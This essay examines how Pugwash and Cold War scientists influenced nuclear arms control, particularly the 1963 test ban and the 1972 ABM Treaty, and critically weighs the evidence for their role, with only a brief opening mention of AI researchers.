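# Cold War arms control scientists and Pugwash as a model for the political role of AI researchers

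## Nuclear scientists in politics and the founding of Pugwash, 1945–1963

During the Cold War, networks of scientists and strategists tried to persuade the nuclear powers to limit their weapons. The best known is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of private meetings that has brought together scientists from rival states since 1957. Many writers credit these networks with a part in the nuclear treaties of the 1960s and 1970s. Political scientists later drew on them to develop the idea of an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose knowledge governments accept as authoritative. From the mid-2010s, scholars and AI researchers began to ask whether the people who build artificial intelligence could similarly influence what states do with it.

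Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or on their use, between states that remain rivals. Disarmament is the more ambitious aim of abolishing the weapons. Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by keeping the ability to retaliate after one. Most nuclear arms control assumes that deterrence will continue. Both sides keep their arsenals but accept limits on their size, or give up certain kinds of weapon or test. These limits can support strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons.

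Rivals seldom take each other's word, so an agreement usually needs verification, the means by which each party checks that the other complies. Scientists have an obvious opening here, since it is partly a technical matter whether an instrument can detect a violation. They have another in Track II diplomacy, which means unofficial policy talks between people from rival states who do not speak for their governments. (Diplomats call the talks Track 1.5 when officials take part as well.)

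### The atomic scientists' movement

Physicists entered nuclear politics before the United States used the atomic bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, sent the government the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before observers from other nations. Their main concern was what would come afterwards. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that it would lose the trust it needed to negotiate international control if it attacked without warning. The government still bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

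After the war, the scientists formed national associations in the United States and Britain, and Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who had signed the Franck report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in December 1945. According to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, the associations wanted politicians to place nuclear weapons under international control before an arms race began. This looked possible for a time. In 1946 the United States proposed at the United Nations that an international authority should run all dangerous nuclear activities, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The talks stalled, even though the scientists had public attention, unmatched expertise and an official proposal fairly close to their wishes, and in 1949 the Soviet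 Union tested a bomb of its own.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb, founded the British association. In 2001 he recalled in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* that once the British government had decided to make a bomb, vice-presidents of the association who were close to the establishment blocked almost any statement against nuclear weapons. The association dissolved in 1959. Rotblat and his American colleagues had meanwhile concluded from the failure at the United Nations that they would have to talk to Soviet scientists. Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any contact under Stalin, so preparations for a joint conference began only after his death in March 1953.

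### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the first conference

An American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, gave the scientists a wider audience in March 1954. The explosion was much larger than expected, and radioactive fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. The crew developed radiation sickness and one man died. Officials maintained that fallout posed little danger to health. Scientists disputed this in public, and Kraft and colleagues regard the dispute as a key source of the opposition to nuclear weapons that grew in the mid-1950s.

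On 9 July 1955 the philosopher and mathematician Bertrand Russell presented what soon became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to the press in London. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died, and British Pugwash, the UK arm of the later organisation, calls this his last public act. Nine of the eleven signatories were Nobel laureates at the time. Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Soviet bloc. The manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the future of the human race in doubt. It urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger.

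Russell, a firm anti-communist, had worked on the text with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. Joliot-Curie also led the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a communist-run body that opposed American nuclear weapons but not Soviet ones. Russell saw the risk of this association and insisted that the conference stay independent of the Federation and every other organisation. The conference took two years to arrange. In July 1957, 22 scientists met in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton. They came from Australia, Austria, Britain, Canada, China, France, Japan, Poland, the Soviet Union and the United States. The founders wanted the project to influence governments, open a channel between scientists, and educate the public.

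Scientists supplied the initiative for Pugwash, but they could act on it only because the superpowers had become willing to tolerate East-West meetings of this kind. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, point out that a political "thaw" had set in after Stalin's death, and that a 1955 conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy had brought together scientists from both blocs. Some intellectuals close to governments had also begun to doubt that formal diplomacy and summits could cope with the arms race.

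### How the conferences worked

A five-member Continuing Committee ran Pugwash from December 1957. Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell came from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States and the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn from the Soviet Union. They chose the venues, the topics and, most importantly, the participants. Scientists could attend only by invitation, often on the recommendation of a past participant, and attending one year did not guarantee an invitation the next. Kraft and Sachse describe Pugwash as "avowedly elitist." Its founders wanted elite scientists to talk to one another and then to political elites, and did not try to build a mass movement.

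A typical Pugwash conference took place in a good hotel over three to five days. Delegates circulated papers in advance and argued about them in closed sessions, on the understanding that nobody would reveal who had said what. The committee kept small rooms free for unplanned meetings and filled the rest of the time with banquets, concerts, picnics and walks. The organisers usually published a statement of findings and recommendations afterwards.

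Everyone attended as an individual. In the Vienna Declaration of 1958, the founders explained why they thought this would work: scientists shared a common language and could find common ground despite their political differences. The accompanying rhetoric included the claim that scientists could even put aside their national loyalties during a discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths and say that the leaders knew they were. Delegates postured along national lines throughout, most of all during Cold War crises. But the myths were useful because they gave scientists a reason to come and some sense of fellowship that could outlast a bad-tempered meeting.

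National groups operated under the committee, ten by 1962 and more than thirty a decade later. Each followed nuclear developments in its own country, reported to the committee every year and paid an agreed contribution. With this structure, Pugwash grew quickly. The London conference of 1962 had 175 participants, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one meeting.

Money was a harder problem, and for several years it involved Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. Eaton was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and liked publicity. In the summer of 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in the village of Pugwash, and Skobel'tsyn, a member of the Continuing Committee, spoke at the ceremony. That September a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that the next session of "his" conference would take place in Moscow because the State Department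 would not admit Chinese physicists. *Patronage Impossible*, Sachse's chapter on Eaton's dealings with the scientists, treats this as what finally exhausted their patience.

The American participants, who had careers and reputations to protect, broke with Eaton. Historians have mostly dismissed him as naive about the Soviet Union, but Zaidi argues in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* that he was genuinely committed to peace and shared some of the scientists' beliefs. Sincere or not, his money made it harder for the scientists to look neutral, as they needed to. An Austrian foundation largely paid for the third and fourth conferences, and in the 1960s the national academy of science in each host country took over the funding. This brought stability and prestige, but also closer ties to governments.

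The break with Eaton was part of a larger choice about Pugwash's purpose. At first the committee planned small private meetings, where influential scientists would work through the points that held up disarmament talks, and large public conferences to alarm the world about nuclear war. Neither worked as well as the committee had hoped. Sachse notes that the private meetings attracted too few people with influence in Washington, and that the 1958 public conference in Austria drew crowds in Vienna but made little impression further west. Even Khrushchev complained that Pugwash was only talk and that the real decision-makers were elsewhere.

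In 1959 Rabinowitch wrote to Rotblat that they could ignore suspicions about their respectability if they wanted to rouse scientists and sway world opinion, but that if they wanted to carry messages between governments, "the trust of the 'establishments' is indispensable". He thought the second task much more important. Russell, by contrast, was moving towards public protest with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and he gradually withdrew from Pugwash. Large meetings continued. In *Pugwash 1962* (1962), the physicist Freeman Dyson reported on two conferences held in England within weeks of each other and found them very different in purpose and character. He described the August meeting in Cambridge as small, informal and confined to a particular subject, like the earlier meetings. *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963), a participant's private notes, put attendance there at perhaps 50, less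 than a third of the number in London the following month.

Pugwash's access to Western governments did improve. Kraft and Sachse see the Moscow conference of 1960 as the turning point, after which the American and British governments began to regard Pugwash as useful and to send their own people. Those who attended included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government consultant; Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser; and the British government scientist Solly Zuckerman. Pugwash emphasized these connections in a 1995 description of itself, claiming that ideas from its discussions "tend to penetrate quickly to the appropriate levels of official policy-making".

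However, Gottstein and Matz (2007), who quote that description in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, observe that most politicians listen to scientific advice only when it agrees with plans they already have. They say politicians may ignore advice because it could cost votes, because the opposition took it up first, or because it reached the wrong office at the wrong time. If they are right, evidence that a minister heard a scientist's proposal and later acted on it does not show that the proposal changed the minister's decision.

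### Soviet delegates and the charge of a front

Kraft and Sachse report that Soviet bloc governments selected Pugwash delegates for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. The Communist Party and the Presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences supervised the Soviet group. At the 1960 Moscow conference, its members presented exactly the positions the party had set, including general and complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests.

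Western critics understandably suspected that Pugwash was a front, a body that appears independent but serves a party or government. Some saw Pugwash scientists as communist stooges. Kraft and colleagues cite later scholars who portrayed scientists campaigning for arms control as "unwitting assets" of Soviet foreign policy, or as an outright threat to Western democracies. In the United States, the suspicion kept funders away, and Eaton alleged that government agencies were watching participants and passing false information about them to politicians and the press.

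Rotblat wrote in his 1962 report as Secretary General that scientists came to the conferences "representing nobody but ourselves". To support this claim, the leadership used the word "peace" sparingly, because Western audiences associated it with Soviet propaganda. It also looked for Western participants from both the left and the right, including some with ties to government. The physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped to organise the first conference, stepped back because he feared that his left-wing commitments would harm its reputation.

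Rotblat's claim does not hold for the Soviet delegates, who came with instructions. As early as 1971, the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash always counted as a non-governmental organisation, because its delegations from communist countries were official. But the strict charge that Pugwash was a front run by Moscow also fits the record badly. Four of the five original committee members were British or American, and the organisation dropped a generous patron largely because he seemed too friendly to the Soviet Union. Historians do find that Moscow treated Pugwash as a resource for its own interests, and that the Western leaders knew this and tried to contain it. Kraft and colleagues write that Soviet attempts to influence Western debates about peace and arms control are well documented, but that their effect on policy remains unclear.

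The arrangement also had an advantage. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in Soviet archives, has called it the "paradox of state strength". Western scientists could criticise their governments freely but often had trouble getting a hearing. Soviet scientists could not dissent, but men like Skobel'tsyn and his colleague Aleksandr Topchiev had direct links to the Kremlin. A Western scientist who persuaded one of them had a chance of reaching the Soviet leadership, which independent outsiders could not have offered.

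The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Pugwash conferences in 1975 and 1982, while the Soviet authorities were persecuting him. The conference paper *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026) describes the letters as an insider's critique of Soviet science diplomacy and of the limits of the dialogue Pugwash had built. His second letter never reached the anniversary meeting he wrote it for.

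### The 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was the first major agreement for which Pugwash claimed some credit. A central technical problem in the negotiations was how to detect underground tests. A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from a distance. An underground explosion may produce little detectable evidence except a tremor, which seismologists of the 1950s could not always distinguish from a small earthquake. A government that wanted to be sure would have to send inspectors to the site.

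In the late 1950s both sides sent scientific experts to settle what a monitoring system could detect. By 1959 these experts were quarrelling over the validity of one another's data, theories and instruments. The American scientists kept stressing the limits of any monitoring system, and each delegation tended to read the evidence in line with its government's position. The quarrel counted against the belief that scientists from opposing blocs would agree if left to talk as scientists. The Soviet participants in Pugwash were hardly freer than these official delegates, which weakens the argument that unofficial meetings would have avoided the problem.

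The negotiators also failed to agree on inspections. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In January 1962 it walked out of the three-power talks with Britain and the United States after 353 meetings.

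At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed that governments install sealed boxes of automatic seismic instruments, which would record tremors without a foreign crew. These "black boxes" would give the West better data from inside Soviet territory, so it would need fewer inspections and the Soviet Union would have fewer foreigners to worry about. That December, Khrushchev offered in a letter to Kennedy to accept a few automatic stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed in Moscow in August 1963 therefore bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

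Four sources credit Pugwash with contributing to the treaty, but they look much more like one account handed down in Pugwash circles than four independent ones. British Pugwash says that the 1962 meeting and the discussions after it "influenced the signing" of the treaty, and its secretary, Street, said the same in 2025 in almost identical words. Gottstein and Matz write that Pugwash played "useful background roles" in preparing for the treaty. Christiansen and Simonen, who are both close to the organisation, use the same phrase in their history *Dialogue Across Divides* (2025), though they elsewhere write of Pugwash's "modest impact on world politics".

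Outside those circles, the historian Kai-Henrik Barth has made the strongest claim. Kraft and Sachse report his view that the conferences generated new ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially in the case of the 1963 treaty and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The black boxes are a fair example of such an idea, and the dates suggest that it may have passed from a Pugwash discussion to the Soviet leader within months. But the boxes were designed to monitor underground tests, which the 1963 treaty does not cover. Doubts about seismic monitoring helped to rule out a complete ban, even though leaders on both sides apparently favoured one. The proposal is therefore better evidence that Pugwash could introduce an idea into negotiations than that it helped to produce the final treaty.

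Pugwash was not the only unofficial channel between Washington and Moscow. Between October 1962 and August 1963, the American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the historian Allen Pietrobon has studied his part in the breakthrough that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Isolating the effect of Pugwash would require separating it from the effects of Cousins's work, public fear of fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. This is very difficult because Pugwash leaders preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone, and many government papers on nuclear policy remain secret.

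Historians of Pugwash have responded by judging it against a somewhat lower standard. James Voorhees, who studied a similar series of Soviet–American meetings, distinguished direct influence on a government's policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. In 2018 Kraft and colleagues thought that Pugwash had arguably achieved indirect influence and may have achieved direct influence as well. Two years later Kraft and Sachse were more guarded. They found both kinds hard to demonstrate, and asked whether a friendship made at a conference, or a remark later passed on to an official, should count as influence at all. They suggested looking at other signs of significance, such as how long the organisation had lasted. That is a reasonable way to write its history, but it does not address whether the scientists changed what governments did. A cautious reading is that Pugwash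 helped keep technical discussion of the test ban going and contributed one proposal that governments took seriously. Nobody has shown that the treaty would have failed or come later without it.

In 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize jointly to Pugwash and Rotblat for their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms" in relations between states and eventually to abolish those arms. The prize shows that a well-informed jury thought their work important, but the committee was rewarding efforts, and its citation does not credit Pugwash with any particular treaty. Supporters nevertheless often cite the prize as proof of what the scientists achieved.

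## Pugwash and the 1972 limits on missile defence

The best evidence that Pugwash influenced a government comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two small sites each for missiles that intercept incoming nuclear warheads. From 1964, American scientists had been telling Soviet colleagues that such defences would make both countries less safe. Later advocates of unofficial talks between scientists rely on this case more than any other, so it matters how much of it the evidence supports.

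### Why a defence could be dangerous

Air defences in the Second World War could help a great deal without stopping every bomber. Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, explained the arithmetic in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina* (1986). If defenders shoot down a tenth of the bombers on each raid, a force of 100 falls to 90 for the second raid and 81 for the third, which limits the damage it can do. With nuclear weapons, one bomber that gets through can destroy a city, so a defence that stops most of a large attack may save very little.

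This makes defending cities look useless. It becomes dangerous when the defence only has to stop the weapons an enemy has left after a first strike. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and whichever strikes first can destroy all but 200 of the other's. Without defences, the victim can fire 200 warheads in reply. That would devastate any country, so neither side has much reason to start a war.

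Suppose each side now has 200 interceptors that never miss. The attacker can stop all 200 warheads fired in reply, but the victim faces 1,000 warheads and still receives 800. (For simplicity, this assumes that those 800 do as much damage to its arsenal as 1,000 did before.) Equal defences have made it much better to strike first. They have also damaged crisis stability, because in a crisis each government would fear losing its ability to retaliate if it waited, and would know that the other had the same fear.

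The victim can restore its ability to retaliate by ensuring that 200 more warheads survive. It then has 400 left after a first strike, the attacker's interceptors stop 200, and 200 arrive. Both countries have now paid for more weapons and are no safer than they were without defences. If the new warheads are as vulnerable as the old ones, only one in five will survive, so the victim needs another 1,000 to have 200 more after an attack. Its rival then sees an arsenal of 2,000 and has a reason to add warheads or interceptors of its own.

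Real interceptors miss, and decoys can fool them. The argument about an arms race still holds, because military planners usually prepare for the other side's defence to work. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who led the American side in talks with Soviet scientists, made this point in Moscow in December 1967. According to the minutes (National Security Archive, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*), he said that each side had to assess the other conservatively and often overreacted. The effect of interceptors also depends on what they protect. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann considered defending a missile base stabilising and defending a large city destabilising. Interceptors at a base help the weapons needed for retaliation survive, while interceptors around a city weaken the other side's retaliation.

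Supporters of missile defence reject much of this. In *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, the Heritage Foundation denied that abandoning the treaty and deploying defences would make nuclear war more likely. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) considers it a fallacy that American weapons provoke an opponent's build-up, or that adversaries share American assumptions. The point about shared assumptions is a serious objection to the story of the treaty. In the early 1960s the Soviet military still wanted to be able to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. It would have found an argument for leaving both countries open to retaliation unfamiliar, and probably unwelcome.

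### From American scientists to the Soviet leadership

*Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista's study of transnational peace movements and their effect on Moscow, makes the fullest case that the scientists nevertheless succeeded. In his account, American scientists developed the argument against ABM systems and persuaded Soviet colleagues of it at Pugwash and in smaller bilateral meetings. Those colleagues took it to Soviet leaders, who then accepted limits. The scientists can be credited with the treaty only if each of these steps happened.

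The argument against missile defence began in the United States. Around 1960, Doty and Jerome Wiesner attended an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT with strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Henry Kissinger. The political scientist Emanuel Adler later traced the thinking behind the treaty to this wider American community. The US government had not yet adopted the scientists' view when they took it to Moscow. Gell-Mann recalled that an early American report against ABM systems had little influence, which he blamed on a problem with security clearances.

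At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, Gell-Mann, Ruina and Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House as deputy national security adviser, presented a paper on the dangers of ABM systems around cities. Out of courtesy, they showed it first to the Soviet delegation, led by Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Gell-Mann recalled in 1997 that Millionshchikov said nothing until everyone had finished breakfast the next morning, then called the paper "completely crazy". Millionshchikov said that people recognised him in the street in Moscow and begged him to protect them from American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh when he added that the Soviet government would not receive a single vote at the next election if it refused to do so.

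Later that year Millionshchikov was more sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change thought informal meetings in between had caused it. This is the most specific evidence of persuasion in the case, but it comes mainly from the people who did the persuading, and accounts of Millionshchikov's views vary. He also gave his breakfast speech in front of a delegation whose members, in Gell-Mann's opinion, were mostly afraid to speak. Some of the apparent change in his views may reflect what he felt able to say, or who was listening.

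Other accounts support this. The physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in *Arms Control Physics* that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, helped persuade their government after the 1964 talks. *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a letter that a committee of Soviet scientists sent to American colleagues in the 1980s. The committee wrote that in the late 1960s American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists that missile defences were futile and would stimulate an arms race. It had a reason to stress the old agreement, since the United States had just revived the idea of missile defence, but it was not obviously convenient for the committee to credit foreigners with changing Soviet minds.

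Much of the persuasion happened outside the main conferences. Participants at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow had proposed a smaller bilateral body, which became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Doty led the American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975. Bernd Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that Pugwash was a useful forum but that scientists needed a smaller and more effective format to influence policy. The study group remained closely connected to Pugwash. Their meetings often coincided, and Doty and Millionshchikov corresponded mostly by cable, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's papers, *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*.

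The Soviet authorities could also stop the group from meeting. In late 1966 Millionshchikov thought he could invite the Americans to Moscow to discuss missiles, but he failed to get clearance and blamed the war in Vietnam. He tried again for September 1967, but permission arrived too late for the Americans to travel, according to a document in the National Security Archive (1967). The meeting took place on 28–30 December. On the first day, Doty regretted that the two sides had not kept in very close contact for the previous three years. This weakens an explanation that depends on frequent contact, because Soviet opinion is supposed to have been changing in those years.

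### The Moscow meeting of December 1967

The minutes of this meeting are the closest thing to a direct record of the argument. Doty came with Wiesner, Ruina, Kissinger, the chemist Franklin Long and the weapons analyst George Rathjens. Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet side, which included Artsimovich, the diplomatic historian Vladimir Khvostov and Georgy Arbatov, a specialist on the United States. Several other Soviet attendees sat at the back and did not speak.

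The Soviet hosts put "ways of reducing anti-ballistic missile systems and keeping them thin" on the agenda, a large change from the Soviet position at Udaipur. The topic was not solely a Soviet initiative, since the Americans had suggested discussing mutually acceptable limits on ABM defences, but the Soviet hosts went further by framing the question as how to reduce the systems.

Ruina explained that the United States now planned a thin system against a small power such as China, which would not work against the Soviet Union. He admitted that Soviet ABM policy had influenced the decision. American opponents of missile defence found it hard to argue that their country should hold back while the Soviet Union went ahead. The American scientists therefore needed Soviet restraint to win the debate at home, so the Soviet participants had reason to treat their advice with some caution.

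The arms-race argument was no longer hypothetical either. Rathjens said that the United States was developing missiles with several warheads each in response to ABM systems. Multiple warheads can overwhelm a defence, but Ruina acknowledged that the other side might see them as first-strike weapons. Aleksandr Shchukin, a senior Soviet participant and an expert in radio engineering, asked whether the Americans really meant that ABM had triggered these missiles, and said that if so, he disagreed. He was rejecting a central part of the American case, even at a friendly meeting almost four years after Udaipur.

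Khvostov thought the Americans had changed their position. He was pleased to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he called very different from what he had heard at Udaipur, and he said that Soviet proposals had always covered both. Wiesner replied that in 1964 the Americans had only just begun to assess the effects of ABM, and he agreed that the two kinds of weapon should be discussed together. Khvostov may have been saving face. But the exchange looks more like a negotiation than like the Americans teaching the Soviets, with the Soviet side coming to accept limits on defences and the American side offering to discuss limits on offensive weapons as well.

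The scientists could not keep the discussion technical. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called the Vietnam war a great gulf between the two sides, and they spent most of the second day discussing it. Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while one side was fighting a war that might lead to a military confrontation. Kubbig calls discussions like these "trans-scientific" because people used technical arguments but were also deciding whether a weapon was desirable and how the two countries should live with each other. The scientists' expertise allowed them to take part in these discussions, but it did not settle those questions.

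### What reached the Soviet leaders

By the late 1960s the Soviet scientists had links to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and members of the commission that handled arms control. The leadership also respected some of the senior scientists to whom the Pugwash participants reported. Evangelista argues that only a small group of political leaders needed convincing, because they made the decisions that followed the first American approach and led to the treaty.

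Political leaders were also paying some attention to the meetings. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABM systems and a Soviet military official argued against it. Soviet delegates very rarely disagreed with one another in front of foreigners, and political leaders noticed the dispute. Officials attended the study group's meeting that December. Evangelista adds that one Soviet Pugwash participant was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the top leadership.

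None of this shows what the scientists advised, or whether anyone followed the advice. Evidence of direct appeals to the leaders is very limited. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), a note of a conversation with Evangelista while he was writing his book, reports that he had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. Secrecy obscures Pugwash's part here, as it does with the test ban, and Paul Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, also points to the organisation's complicated structure. The missing records are therefore not good evidence that the scientists stayed silent, but they do mean that this step in the argument rests on opportunity and timing.

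There is more direct evidence in an internal Soviet report on fifteen years of Pugwash, which Millionshchikov's office drafted for the Academy's leadership in September 1972. In the passages Evangelista (2023) quotes in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, the office claimed that several Pugwash proposals had later helped governments to work out treaties, including the ABM Treaty, and that participants could "unofficially inform" the responsible government bodies. The report is valuable because a Soviet insider wrote it for a Soviet audience within months of the treaty. However, Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee and was justifying its work to his superiors. He also claimed credit for the test ban and the agreements on non-proliferation, the seabed and biological weapons, and such a broad claim is weak evidence that Pugwash influenced any one of them.

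The Soviet government adopted the scientists' language, citing strategic stability as a reason to limit ABM systems both in public and in private talks with American officials. Evangelista takes this as a sign that people who held the view had reached the leadership. It could also have been tact, since negotiators who wanted a deal would naturally describe it in terms that Americans liked. Some of the scientists involved were sceptical at the time. Before the official talks opened, Time's *Arms Control* reported that Rathjens, who had been at the Moscow meeting, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected grave difficulties because the two countries' basic assumptions about defence differed so much.

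### Martin's reassessment

In 2022 Rani Martin, a researcher supported by the Forethought Foundation, used the case to test common claims about Track II diplomacy. She relied mainly on Evangelista's book, so her study mostly reassesses his evidence. Her ratings are useful because they separate claims that supporters of Pugwash often treat as one.

| Claim about the meetings | Martin's rating of the evidence |
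|---|---|
| They produced new policy ideas | None |
| They changed participants' policy preferences | Strong |
| Those preferences would not have changed otherwise | Weak |
| Participants changed policy by taking ideas to governments | Weak |
| They helped governments share information | None |
| They built relationships between participants | Strong |
| They advanced solutions acceptable to both sides | Weak |

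Martin found no sign of new ideas because the Americans arrived with a complete argument and set out to convince the Soviet scientists of it. They were passing on an existing proposal, so the case is poor evidence for the popular belief that private meetings let experts invent solutions that officials have missed.

Martin rated the evidence on changed preferences as strong, largely because of Millionshchikov. That seems a little generous when so much depends on one man, although the Soviet agenda of 1967 supports her rating. To decide whether he and others would have changed their minds anyway, she asked how else they could have come across the argument. The main alternative was to read American journals, where writers discussed ABM systems in terms of American interests. In person, Americans could explain why limits would also suit the Soviet Union, answer objections and try again. Soviet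 scientists had got to know them and had some reason to think them sincere. But a few independent-minded Soviet citizens turned against ABM systems through their own reading and reflection, without attending Pugwash.

The scientists' relationships mattered because they made the scientists more willing to listen to one another, but they did not create trust between the governments. Martin found no evidence that either government used Pugwash to share its ABM plans, or that friendships among participants made officials more confident that the other side would comply.

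### Other reasons for Moscow to agree

The Soviet leaders may simply have given up a weapon that did not work. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, of the US National Security Council staff, wrote that very few missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the ABM system around Moscow. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) adds that the system could handle only six or seven incoming missiles. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), an American memorandum, reports that by May 1969 the United States had built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm a far larger Soviet defence than its intelligence agencies expected.

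Those are American judgements, and it is unclear whether Soviet leaders shared them. Martin considered two possibilities about equally likely. If the leaders' technical advisers were all pessimistic, the leaders would have given up little by agreeing to limits and would have accepted them without the stability argument. If some advisers remained optimistic, as Evangelista believes, the scientists' warnings could have been crucial.

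If Soviet doubts about the technology decided the matter, American scientists may still have encouraged those doubts. They had always argued both that ABM systems would fail and that they would be destabilising. Ruina told the Moscow meeting that even an advanced system would not give a sure defence. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published a major article on ABM systems in *Scientific American*, where Soviet experts could read it. But Soviet engineers could have developed these doubts from their own failed projects, without foreign help.

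Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some kind of arms control agreement. Martin doubts that this was enough. Leaders who expected a new generation of interceptors to work would have been reluctant to give up deploying it merely to improve relations. But the wish for an agreement and pessimism about the technology make a plausible explanation together, even if neither does alone. Evangelista mentions other pressures towards restraint, including the cost of the arms race and fear of war. The two arsenals were also approaching parity, or rough equality, so Soviet leaders could accept limits without fixing themselves in second place.

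They could also have heard the stability argument from American officials. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Gell-Mann, who misdates the summit to 1965, thought that Kistiakowsky, Doty and Kaysen's conversations with officials helped the idea catch on in both governments. If he is right, the scientists may have influenced the Soviet government partly through American officials. It is also hard to separate scientists from officials here. The National Security Archive notes that Kissinger was still a White House consultant when he attended the 1967 meeting. A little over a year later he was President Nixon's national security adviser, and he later negotiated with the Soviet ambassador through a private channel.

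The American government had its own reasons to sign. The National Security Archive reports that Nixon's senior officials valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet strategic threat. Evangelista's chain explains only the Soviet signature, which also has several other good explanations.

Kubbig nevertheless claims that the American scientists brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". The record supports only the weaker claim that they probably changed the views of some influential Soviet colleagues, who plausibly made limits easier for the leaders to accept. Whether the leaders would have accepted limits without this influence depends on what they thought of their own missile defences, which nobody has established.

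Martin described the case more strongly than her ratings might suggest, calling it a "big win" for Track II diplomacy and proof that such diplomacy could have very large effects. One reader replied that this was hard to reconcile with her view that the leaders might just as well have agreed without the scientists, and asked her to state probabilities. A doctoral student working on the history of arms control asked whether she thought the discussions were necessary for the treaty or had only contributed to it. She answered that they were not necessary, because bargaining might have led the Soviet Union to accept an American proposal. But she thought this unlikely, and believed that Pugwash had made a very significant contribution.

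The same student objected that studying a dialogue because it is famous for succeeding cannot show how often dialogues succeed. Martin agreed, but she wanted to know how large a success can be, which is worth knowing if a few very large successes account for most of the value of such projects. That is a fair defence for a funder who can support many projects and tolerate failures, but only if the success is real. This is harder to judge in a celebrated case, because a case can become celebrated through a good story as well as good evidence, and here the participants wrote much of the story themselves. The case can show how persuasion between scientists might reach a government, but not how many similar meetings achieved nothing.

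### The treaty and the arms race

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred each country from defending its whole territory and permitted one ABM site around the capital and another around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Each side would use its own satellites and other intelligence equipment to verify compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1974 the two countries amended the treaty to allow only one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States chose to defend a missile base.

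A separate agreement signed at the same summit limited the number of offensive missile launchers for five years, but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, predicted that critics would complain of a "worthless" defence for missiles, a "useless" one for Washington, and no reduction in the offensive threat.

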